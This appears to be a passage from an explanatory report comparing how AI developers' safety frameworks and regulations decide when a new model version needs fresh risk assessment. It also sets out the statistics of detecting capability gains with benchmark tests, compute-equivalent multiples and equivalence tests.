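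The reference has changed along with the margin. A new model must now surpass every model that Anthropic has analysed, so the key comparison is with the strongest of them. Claude Sonnet 5 was compared with the company's Opus and Mythos models as well as its own predecessor, which fits this rule. Crossing the margin now requires a public analysis, whereas in 2025 it required a month of comprehensive testing. A model that stays below the margin can be left until the next Risk Report.

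Anthropic mostly justifies the looser wording by saying that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of safeguards for future models proved too rigid. The policy gives no separate reason for dropping the fourfold margin.

Google DeepMind made a similar change in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), which does not use multiples of effective compute. The company would assess the risks of a later version again if that version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The company said such a change might undermine the earlier justification for considering the model's risks acceptable.

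Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) makes that reason a condition. A later version now needs a new full assessment only if it has new capabilities or a material increase in performance and the company also believes that the increase could materially undermine the earlier justification. If the last assessed version was far below every threshold, Google DeepMind can therefore skip the full assessment even after a material gain.

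Under the framework, when the company finishes a round of post-training, testers compare the resulting checkpoints with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. They consider each new checkpoint's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks, which measure how much the model has changed. They may then run light versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds and to measure how far below it is.

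The procedure is mainly for later versions of a model, defined as those whose basic abilities come mostly from the same original training run. The company may also use it to decide whether non-frontier models need a full assessment. A frontier model from a new training run counts as a new model and gets a full assessment before its first external release, not counting some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Anthropic's 2025 rule did not make this distinction, so in principle a model from a new training run could have avoided a comprehensive assessment if it gained less than 4x.

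Google DeepMind still uses a safety buffer but does not define it numerically. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company may test more often or move these thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. It may also move a threshold that a model has already reached if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level.

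OpenAI's rule depends least on a reference model. As METR quotes it, Version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability ..." if no existing safeguards report addresses its risks. The examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as incremental updates "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Because of the word "unexpectedly", an update with a large improvement that OpenAI predicted does not clearly fit the second example, although the general rule could still cover it.

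### The European and Californian rules

The European Commission's code of practice also has two stages. Developers run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each developer chooses and must justify its own trigger points, which can be based on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or the computation available per answer, among other things. A developer could use a fourfold rise in effective compute as a trigger point, but the code doesn't require this.

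Under the code, if a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined", it must update its report on the model and repeat the full risk assessment where earlier parts of it no longer apply. Google DeepMind's wording closely matches this. One example the code gives is a material change in capabilities, whether from further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer. If the developer makes the change deliberately and plans to release it, it must finish the assessment before the release. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

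One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. Such a model also needs no independent outside evaluation, and its developer need not publish a summary of its report on the model. A reference model must normally have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received the report. But a model that was on the market before the code's publication can qualify without that assessment if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model may then be exempt based on a comparison with a model that nobody has assessed to the code's standard.

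The code sets three conditions for the new model. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, it must know of no differences in the model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. Third, the model's benchmark scores, on tests of general capabilities as well as those specific to the risk, must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor score increases that do not materially raise the risk.

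This condition is strict because it must hold on all the benchmarks. If two versions are equally capable, each has about an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. With ten independent benchmarks, the new version would score no higher on all ten only about once in a thousand times. Whether an equally capable version meets the condition therefore depends on the size of the margin of error and the allowance for minor increases, and the code gives no figure for either.

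To get the exemption, a developer has to show that there is no material gap, and the safety margin that the code requires for measurement error makes this harder when the test is noisy. In the 500-item example with a paired standard error of 2.2 points, a version that is truly two points better would score no higher than its predecessor almost one time in five, so scoring no higher is not enough by itself. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, by contrast, a model needed no further testing unless the developer found a large gap.

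The code lets a developer use another company's model as the reference if it has "sufficient visibility" into that model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. A developer automatically meets this condition if it has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters, but the code does not specify how much less would be enough. G42's policy is more permissive because it requires less information about the outside model. According to METR, G42 presumes that its own model is below a capability threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold.

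California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Google DeepMind uses a similar phrase, "substantial modification", for a version that meets its two conditions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

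### Who decides, and what critics object to

The main rules differ as follows:

| Rule | Reference model | Measure | Margin | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 (2024) | Model at the last round of tests | Effective compute; time | 6x; three months | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Last comprehensively assessed model | Automated tests, as effective compute; time | 4x; six months | Anthropic; its Responsible Scaling Officer can require more |
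| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | None fixed; existing safeguards reports | Chance of reaching a threshold | "Plausible" | OpenAI |
| European Commission's code, exemption | Safe reference model | Light benchmarks, general and risk-specific | No higher, within a negligible error | Developer; the AI Office can request evidence |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Last fully assessed checkpoint | General benchmarks and model characteristics | "Material", and able to undermine the earlier justification | Google; no named person or body |
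| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | All publicly analysed models | None specified | "Significantly more capable" | Anthropic; its Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy |

In every case, the company that wants to release the model is also the first to judge whether the model has changed enough to matter. A numerical margin limits that judgement because the company sets it before seeing the results, whereas the company can decide what a word such as "material" means after seeing the scores.

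In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team welcomes the clearer account of when the company reassesses new versions, but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. The framework does not specify who makes which decisions or who can block a release. Internal teams could easily disagree about whether an improvement is material, and the framework does not specify how the company would settle the matter, so the public has no way to know. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

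In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving personal views on Anthropic's rewrite, a member of the company expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". The post argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought the policy could not change, but it does not address the objection that outsiders can check a stated number more easily than an undefined phrase, even if the company may later change the number.

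Anthropic's record supports both sides of this argument. Because its policy specified a deadline and a 6x buffer, the company could report that it had missed the deadline by three days and had failed to establish the buffer in one domain. It could not have reported such failures against an undefined phrase. But the 4x margin was never as objective as it looked. Anthropic had no settled way to measure effective compute, so it had to use judgement in choosing the tests, their weights and the baseline. A threshold that the developer can measure directly, such as a gain in points on a named set of items, would avoid much of this difficulty if the developer set it before the test.

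Anthropic has also used a relative trigger because an absolute threshold had become too hard to judge. Under its earlier policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had addressed the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that the model had reached this level, and considered the necessary assessments more subjective than it would like. It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below the absolute threshold. Later models are always compared with Opus 4.5, so a series of small updates cannot gradually raise the baseline. However, Anthropic did not define "clearly" numerically.

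## How large a score difference a fourfold rise in effective compute should produce

Anthropic's 2025 rule set its margin at a fourfold rise in effective compute, but tests are scored in points. To apply such a rule, a developer has to know how many points a fourfold rise should add to the score on its test. That number also determines how many items the test needs.

### Reading a compute multiple off a curve

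The usual method comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), who compared ways of improving a finished model, such as connecting it to a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. These techniques raise scores on different tests, and ten points may be a bigger advance on one test than on another. They therefore estimated how much extra training compute would have raised the score by the same amount, and called this the *compute-equivalent gain*.

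The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its score with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that an unimproved model would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For the third step, the analyst tests models from a *baseline family*, trained by the same method with different amounts of compute, and fits a curve f to their scores. Reading the curve backwards gives

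compute-equivalent gain = f⁻¹(higher score)/C.

To compare two versions, a developer takes C from the old version and the higher score from the new one. The baseline family is then the set of models trained with the old version's method.

In one of Davidson's examples, 200 times as much training compute raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 52% to 72%. Improving how the answer-checking model was trained added 8 points without the larger model. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, that 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds 8.7 points, and a fourfold increase adds about 5.2 points in this example, since log₁₀ 4 is about 0.6.

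A developer can sometimes show a fourfold gain without using the curve. If the new version outscores a baseline model trained with four times the old version's compute, the gain is at least fourfold. Many of Davidson and colleagues' estimates are lower bounds of this kind. For example, Toolformer, a small model with access to tools such as a calculator, outscored GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. But a developer can't make this comparison if the old version was its largest model, because it has no larger baseline model.

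### Why the slope changes along the curve

A straight line can only be right over part of the range, because scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use an S-shaped curve instead. They fitted 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks with

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(c − d))),

where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and a its steepness. All the models and benchmarks share one scale, on which GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Within a family of models trained by the same method, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

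c = k ln F + b.

Better training methods raise b. A fourfold rise in effective compute therefore adds k × ln 4, or 1.39k, to a model's capability. Ho and his co-authors had enough data to estimate k for three families of Meta's Llama models. Their estimates were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. At the average, a fourfold rise adds 0.23 units of capability, with a range of 0.17 to 0.28 across the three families.

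How many points this adds depends on the benchmark's steepness and on the old version's score. The scale has no natural unit, so Ho's team set the steepness of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, to 1. On a test with an assumed steepness of 2, the average k gives:

| Old version's score | Score after a fourfold rise | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 61.4% | 11.4 |
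| 80% | 86.4% | 6.4 |
| 90% | 93.5% | 3.5 |
| 95% | 96.8% | 1.8 |

The same advance raises the score by six times as many points in the middle of the scale as at 95%. Chance error also shrinks near the top, which partly offsets the smaller gain. Detecting a fourfold rise in effective compute takes about three times as many test items when the old version scores 90% as when it scores 50%.

Other work finds similar flattening. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) estimates that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. A fourfold rise would then remove about 19% of the errors, raising a score of 90% to 91.9%. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to MMLU-Pro scores and finds that, near the top, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 points. A fourfold rise would add about 0.6 to 1.2 points.

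The capability of the leading models rose steadily on the common scale, which draws on harder benchmarks as models near the maximum score on the easier ones. A benchmark curve that flattens near the top therefore does not mean that the models have stopped improving.

### How many items the test needs

The number of items depends on the size of the difference that the developer wants to detect. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the line for significance, chance would push the measured one below it half the time. To reach a power of 80%, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, which makes 2.8 in all. This is the *minimum detectable difference*, δ:

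δ = 2.8 × √(V/n).

Here n is the number of items and V is the variance of the difference on one item. Turning the formula round gives the number of items needed:

n = 7.85 × V/δ²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. Miller gives both formulas in a general form for paired comparisons, with

V = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B.

As in the formula for repeated answers, ω² is the question noise that remains after pairing, and the other two terms are the noise in the two versions' answers. A developer can estimate all three from earlier tests. If the questions come in groups, each term must be adjusted for the grouping, and Miller also provides the adjusted forms.

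For two versions that score near 50% and answer each item once, a single score has a variance of 0.25. V is then 0.5 in an unpaired comparison and 0.25 in a paired one with the typical correlation of 0.5. Two assumed slopes, one steep and one shallow, give very different requirements:

| Assumed slope | Worth of a fourfold rise | Items needed, unpaired | Items needed, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points per tenfold compute | 12 points | 273 | 137 |
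| 5 points per tenfold compute | 3 points | about 4,360 | about 2,180 |

Pairing halves the number of items needed at either slope, while a slope four times as steep cuts that number by a factor of sixteen, because n is inversely proportional to the square of δ. A developer therefore gains more from choosing a test whose scores respond strongly to compute than from pairing on a less responsive test, although it can also pair on the more responsive one.

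Measured slopes lie mostly between these two or below them. Besides the 8.7 points in the mathematics example, Davidson and colleagues use a slope of 15 points per tenfold for HotpotQA, a question-answering test. It rests on only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on outside estimates of their training compute. The table below assumes paired comparisons at scores near 50%, or near 90% for MMLU-Pro:

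| Test | Points per tenfold compute | Worth of a fourfold rise | Items needed, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 15 | 9.0 | about 240 |
| Any test as steep as WinoGrande, at its midpoint, by the curve of Ho and colleagues | about 10 | 5.8 | about 580 |
| Mathematics benchmark | 8.7 | 5.2 | about 720 |
| MMLU-Pro, near the top | 1 to 2 | 0.6 to 1.2 | about 4,900 to 19,500 |

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 items, so at the shallower of its two slopes even the whole test would be too short.

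Tests of AI agents often have far fewer tasks, since each can take hours to build and run. With 30 tasks, one attempt at each and scores near 50%, the minimum detectable difference is about 36 points unpaired and 26 paired. Even if scores rise 20 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, a gain of 26 points corresponds to a nineteenfold increase, and one of 36 points to an increase of more than sixtyfold. At that rate, a fourfold increase would produce a gain of 12 points, which a paired test on 30 tasks would detect only about a quarter of the time, though the formula is approximate with so few tasks. A developer that relied on such a test to apply a fourfold rule would therefore usually find no significant difference after a fourfold increase.

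Repeated answers can help a great deal. Miller takes a test of 198 items on which item means are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Each model's answer-noise variance is 1/6, and ω² is 1/12. (Miller's paper uses 1/9, the mistaken variance already described, and so prints 13.2 and 7.5 points where the correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8.) The effect of repeating is:

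| Answers per item from each version | Minimum detectable difference | Equivalent rise in compute at 20 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 points | 4.4-fold |
| 10 | 6.8 points | 2.2-fold |
| No limit | 5.7 points | 1.9-fold |

At the steep slope, this test has slightly too little power to detect a fourfold rise with one answer per item, but more than enough with ten. At 5 points per tenfold rise in effective compute, however, a difference of 6.8 points would correspond to a 23-fold rise. A fourfold rise would produce only 3 points, and no number of repeated answers could bring the smallest detectable difference down to that level.

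Few test makers publish the smallest score difference their test can detect. Khan and Sarun Kumar put it at about 4 points among the top systems for their test of 322 customer messages. The unpaired formula gives the same figure at the best system's score of 96.6%.

### Where the curve cannot be read backwards

A flat curve makes a test insensitive and any compute multiple read from it unreliable. At 1.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a one-point error in the score changes the multiple by a factor of 4.6.

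Davidson and colleagues studied Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical text. Using a straight-line method, they estimated that the fine-tuning was worth 5 times the training compute on GSM8K and 1,700 times on MATH, a harder mathematics test. With majority voting as well, the estimates rose to 6 times on GSM8K and 1,200,000 times on MATH. They considered some of these figures implausibly high and suspected that scores on the harder tests do not rise in a straight line.

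Scores can even fall as models grow. On Aqua, a test of algebra problems, a model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion. Using that curve to convert the gain from step-by-step reasoning into an equivalent change in model size gave a value of 0.05, as if the reasoning had shrunk the model by 95%, even though it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that base models, which have had only the first phase of training, often scored lower than others trained with less compute.

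Estimates also depend on which model family is used as the baseline. Using the PaLM models, Davidson first estimated that step-by-step reasoning was worth more than 9 times the training compute on many benchmarks. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size, which lowered its scores and made extra compute look less useful. With models that were probably better trained, the estimates on seven other benchmarks ranged from 1.2 to 2 times the training compute, though these benchmarks also involved less mathematics.

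At the bottom of the curve, the problem is that models rarely succeed. Ho and colleagues write that few models perform well on their newest benchmarks, so their estimates of how difficult those benchmarks are remain very uncertain and are probably too high. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, most of the scores they collected were low. Tests of dangerous capabilities are likely to have this problem while models remain safely below the threshold, which is when a developer most wants to measure how fast they are approaching it.

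Extrapolation adds another error. The multiple refers to the *baseline's* compute, so a developer whose old version was the largest of its family has to extend the old curve beyond its last point to reach the new version's score. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried both this and an alternative in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (this is a different Wang from the one who measured noise in evaluations). They trained about 1,700 models to compare the usual kind of language model, which writes one word after another, with a less efficient kind that fills in masked words. They used each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, because loss is much less noisy than a test score.

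When they extended the less efficient family's curve to the other family's best loss, they found it would need 10.5 times as much compute, but reaching that point would take about ten times the compute of their largest training run. They also found how much less compute the more efficient family needed to match the less efficient family's best loss. This comparison stayed within the range they had measured and gave a multiple of 12.8. They preferred it because a little noise in the slope of an extended curve can change the multiple substantially.

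A developer could do the same by training a few small models with the new version's method and finding how much less compute they need to match the old version. Davidson's group mention this as an equally valid definition, but warn that the two definitions give different answers if an improvement helps more at one scale than at another. This approach also requires extra training runs, and small models can't match a large model's score on a test they always fail.

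Wang and colleagues later trained three kinds of model with three times their previous maximum compute. All three had a loss about 1.1% higher than the curves predicted, a difference equivalent to roughly a fifth more compute. Because the errors were about the same size, the gaps between the models' losses were almost exactly as predicted. For the same reason, a developer can trust the difference between two curves further beyond the data than either curve alone.

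A measure with no ceiling, such as METR's time horizon, avoids the flat ends. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) plots the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute. Lines with one shared slope fit 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude, with an R² (the share of the variation that the fit explains) of 0.91. Ho's team also fitted a formula that converts capability into time horizon. It implies that a fourfold rise in compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.4, or by 1.8 to 2.8 with the lowest and highest k. METR's plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5 alone spanned more than a factor of ten, so the measure is still too imprecise to apply a fourfold margin.

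### Why pairing does not fix an uncertain slope

If g is the gain in points and s is the slope per tenfold compute, the multiple is 10^(g/s). Pairing reduces the error in g. The slope comes from other models, tested at other times, so giving both versions the same questions leaves its error as it was. For modest errors, the relative error in the logarithm of the multiple is about

√((error of g/g)² + (error of s/s)²).

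The second part of the error can be about 25%, since the values of k for the three Llama families have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their average. If a new version gains 12 points on 137 paired items, the error in the gain is 36% of its size, and combining this with a 25% error in the slope gives a total of 44%. A test with a hundred times as many items would reduce the total only to about 25%. The best estimate of the rise in effective compute would still be fourfold, with a range of 2.8-fold to 5.7-fold at one standard error either side.

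*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the capability of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 for the June 2024 version and 1.97 for the October version. Dividing the gain of 0.16 by each k gives rises in effective compute of 2.2-fold, 2.4-fold and 3.8-fold, all below the fourfold margin. The next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 2.22 when allowed to reason at length. That gain of 0.25 was a 3.5-fold rise with a k of 0.20 but an eightfold rise with a k of 0.12. Even if both capability estimates had been exact, the choice of Llama family would have decided whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted as notably more capable.

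Fitting one line to models of all kinds gives more data but a biased slope. When Ho's team did this, k rose to 0.22. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better training methods, so the slope includes some of the benefit of the methods. A developer that fitted its curve to its own successive releases would make the same mistake. It would expect too large a score gain from a fourfold rise in effective compute, and real fourfold rises would then fall short of its margin.

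A developer has to choose a slope, k, to fix the margin in points before the test. On a test with a steepness of 2 where the old version scores 50%, a fourfold rise in effective compute raises the score by 8 points if k is 0.12 and by nearly 14 if it is 0.20. If the developer assumes the higher value and the lower one is correct, a version could improve by the equivalent of a tenfold rise before it reached the margin. The shallower slope is the more cautious choice, but it requires nearly three times as many items.

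### Why gains from post-training fit badly

Extra pretraining tends to improve a model at most things, whereas fine-tuning, tools and better prompts often improve it at only a few. The same version can therefore have very different effective-compute multiples on different tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT improved human ratings of how well it followed instructions as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have. On some language benchmarks, the gain was equivalent to using more than 130 times the compute, and on many others there was no gain. The first figure makes the method look better than it is, because InstructGPT was trained directly to get high ratings from people.

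Zhang and colleagues found a similar divide with thousands of openly available models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of fine-tuned models exceed. This boundary followed an S-shaped curve much more regularly than the base models' scores did. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. They were far below it on hard mathematics problems and on following instructions, so fine-tuning had much more to add there. At the same pretraining compute, the mathematics boundary also rose with each generation of models, while the boundaries for four of the six tests hardly moved. A developer that averaged a mathematics test with a knowledge test would therefore get a multiple that wasn't accurate for either test.

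Gains in some skills can't be expressed as a multiple of training compute. A model with a browser can look up today's news, but no amount of pretraining would let a model without one do so. For these skills, Davidson's group suggest comparing two agent set-ups, although they found little data for such comparisons.

More computation per answer can also raise scores and be mistaken for more training. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, generates many candidate programs and submits a few. A version with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidates per problem outscored one with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand, although the larger version had about 100 times the training compute. A compute multiple therefore applies only to a stated number of attempts, which must be the same for the old version, the new version and the baseline family.

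Most of the techniques in Davidson's survey improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, at least on the benchmarks where researchers had tested them. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Researchers tend to report the tests where their technique does best, so the typical gain is probably smaller. Still, a single cheap technique could take a model past a fourfold margin on the tests it affects. Davidson's group suspect that each technique adds less when others are already in use, so a developer can't simply multiply the gains from several.

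## How to show that a new version is not notably more capable

On a test of 30 agent tasks, even a paired comparison would miss a fourfold rise in effective compute about three quarters of the time, or more often if scores respond weakly to compute. A developer that took "no significant difference" to mean "no notable change" would therefore clear most versions that had made this jump. With a smaller test the developer would clear more of them, and with only four items it would clear every model, because no result could be significant.

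Published results often cannot settle whether two models differ. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between models and their compressed copies, and checked whether each could reveal a difference or confirm that any difference was under two points. Neither was possible in 69% of the comparisons for copies of older models and 78% for copies of newer ones.

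Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, and none came with the item-level results needed to check the claim. These omissions were the main fault, since 10 of the 11 claims with enough information to assess had enough items for a two-point margin by Singh's approximate standard.

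### A test that can exclude a jump

An *equivalence test* reverses the starting assumption. The analyst assumes that the new version has made a notable jump, and gives up this assumption only if the data contradict it. The developer first fixes an *equivalence margin*, the largest gain that it will still treat as no notable change. After the test, the analyst calculates

upper limit = measured gain + 1.645 × standard error.

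If the true gain were as large as the margin, this upper limit would fall below the margin only 5% of the time. A limit below the margin therefore excludes a notable jump at the 5% level. Singh uses the full procedure, *two one-sided tests*, which also excludes an equally large loss, but a developer concerned only about gains needs just the upper limit. Medical researchers use the same one-sided test, called a *non-inferiority test*, to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one.

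Suppose a new version scores one point higher than its reference model and the margin is three points. If the standard error is 1.5 points, the upper confidence limit on the gain is 3.5 points, so the test does not rule out a jump. If the standard error is 1.0, the limit is 2.6 points, which is within the margin, so the test rules one out. The one-point gain is not statistically significant in either case, so a developer that looked only for a significant difference would have cleared the version even with the larger standard error.

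Pairing alone can change the result. With about 2,200 items and scores near 50%, the unpaired standard error is 1.5 points. At the typical correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error to 1.06 points and the upper limit to 2.7 points. Pairing also matters more in an equivalence test because noise makes the test harder to pass, which gives the developer a reason to use the most precise method available. If the developer only had to find no significant difference, noise would make passing easier.

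Each end of a 90% confidence interval is a one-sided 95% limit, so the analyst can read the result from where that interval lies. With a three-point margin:

| Measured gain | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | Undecided |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | No notable jump |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Better, but not notably |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 to 4.1 | Better, perhaps notably |
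| 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 to 6.6 | Notable jump |

For an 80% chance of excluding a jump, the test needs

n = 6.18 × V/(m − g)²

items, where V is the variance of the difference on one item, m the margin and g the true gain. With a three-point margin and scores near 50%, this gives:

| True gain | Items needed, unpaired | Items needed, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3,430 | 1,720 |
| 1 point | 7,730 | 3,860 |
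| 2 points | 30,900 | 15,500 |

A version that has really gained two points is within the margin, but few developers could prove it.

Singh found a bigger benefit from pairing, because a compressed copy gets nearly the same items right as its original. Pairing reduced the number of items needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark. For a two-point margin, MMLU needed 2,164 items and GPQA, a harder science test, needed only 749. The compressed copies typically differed from their originals on 14% of MMLU items and 4.8% of GPQA items. For a given margin, this rate determines how many items are needed, regardless of their difficulty. Singh says these item counts give the two-sided test 80% power, but that is the one-sided test's power, and the two-sided test has only 60% because it can fail on either side. A developer should not use these counts for an update, which may change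 many more answers. If the versions disagree on 25% of items, a two-point margin requires about 3,860 items.

### Setting the margin

A developer that sets the margin after seeing the results can always choose one wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would meet, but warns that these margins only show which effects the data rule out and do not establish equivalence. One replication with 33 cases could rule out only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper treats such a result as inconclusive.

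In the audit, Singh at first used the largest difference each source had reported as its margin, which raised the number of claims resting on too few items from one to five. Singh later withdrew the analysis because those differences were measured results, not standards that anyone had set.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) counts differences of up to five points among eight models with similar results as negligible, because the gap between these models and another group was 30 to 48 points. It also repeats the analysis with margins of three and seven points. Basing the margin on the gap between groups suits a customer choosing between models, but a difference that is small by that standard can still matter for a safety decision.

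A safety margin should be based on the earlier risk assessment. The developer estimates how much more capable a model would have to be to invalidate that assessment, then converts the difference into points. For example, if a fourfold increase in effective compute would invalidate it and scores rise 8.7 points per tenfold increase, the margin is 5.2 points. If specialists think the reference model may be within a factor of two of a capability threshold, the margin should be no more than 2.6 points. The developer may need a different margin for each kind of risk.

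The sensitivity of the test should not affect this choice. In Wang's example, two models are right 60% and 61% of the time on each of 100 items. With one answer per item, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, which is too large to detect the gap. With 184 answers per item, a measured gap of one point is just significant, so a rule that treated any significant gain as a jump would require a full assessment only because the developer had tested more carefully. An equivalence test with a three-point margin would clear the new version, because the upper limit on the difference would be 1.8 points. By Singh's counts, 11 of the 1,707 comparisons showed both a significant difference and, with confidence, a difference of less than two points.

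A developer with too few items for its margin can add items or answers. Singh would also let the developer widen the margin if it reports the one it used, but that is reasonable only if the original margin was chosen for convenience. If the margin was based on the risk, a developer that cannot meet it should treat the result as inconclusive and run the full assessment.

### Who bears the burden of proof

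A developer can assess a new version only if its gain is significantly above zero, which puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects a jump. Or it can assess every version unless the test excludes a jump, which puts the burden on the developer. With a three-point margin and one-sided tests at the 5% level, the two rules make these errors:

| Standard error | Assess only if the gain is significant: three-point jumps missed | Assess unless a jump is excluded: unchanged versions assessed |
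|---|---|---|
| 2.0 points | 56% | 56% |
| 1.5 points | 36% | 36% |
| 1.0 points | 9% | 9% |

Noise leads to missed jumps under the looser rule and needless assessments under the stricter one, because each rule makes the opposite error only 5% of the time. The European Commission's exemption for models no more capable than a safe reference is closer to the stricter rule, and Anthropic's 2025 rule was closer to the looser one, though neither specified a statistical test.

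The choice depends on how much harm each error would do. If a missed jump would do 50 times as much harm as a needless assessment, the developer should assess whenever the chance of a jump exceeds 2%. The ratio is hard to estimate. Most jumps leave a model below every capability threshold, so missing one usually does no harm, but the worst cases could be catastrophic. Needless assessments can also reduce safety by taking specialists away from the models that most need attention. In 2024, Anthropic gave a similar reason for testing less often.

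The European Commission's code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data, but it also lets developers avoid repeating earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead allowed for a possibly long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold, but the company could not rule out the risk and would choose to apply the stronger safeguards.

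The stricter rule seems better for a precise test. At a standard error of 1.0, it sends fewer than one in ten unchanged versions for full assessment, which is acceptable when each assessment takes about a month.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose three successive releases each raise effective compute 1.9-fold. None of them triggers a 4x rule that compares each release with its immediate predecessor, even though the total rise is 1.9³, or 6.9x. If the developer instead compares each release with the last fully assessed model, the second release is at 3.6x and the third, at 6.9x, triggers an assessment.

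A fixed reference also makes the change easier to measure. At 8.7 points per tenfold compute, each release gains 2.4 points and all three gain 7.3. With 720 paired items, the developer would find the gain from one release significant only about a quarter of the time, but the total gain significant about 97% of the time. The 97% figure would probably be somewhat lower in practice, because versions further apart tend to agree less on individual items.

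*TAME* (2026) shows small errors accumulating in a system that repeatedly edits its own prompt. In a stress test with few items per decision and no required margin of improvement, the system accepted 12 edits per run, and 45% of them brought no real gain. In 7 of 10 runs, the score at some point fell more than 0.02 below that of an earlier version, although each edit had looked like an improvement when the system accepted it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also notes that its bounds apply to a single test and do not limit the error that builds up over many generations.

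A developer that can compare only with the previous release could divide the margin instead. If it expects three releases between full assessments, it can allow each a factor of 1.6, since 1.6³ is about 4. The first release at 1.9x would then trigger an assessment. But dividing the margin in points by three requires nine times as many test items, so keeping the last fully assessed model available for testing usually takes fewer resources.

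### Checking again and again

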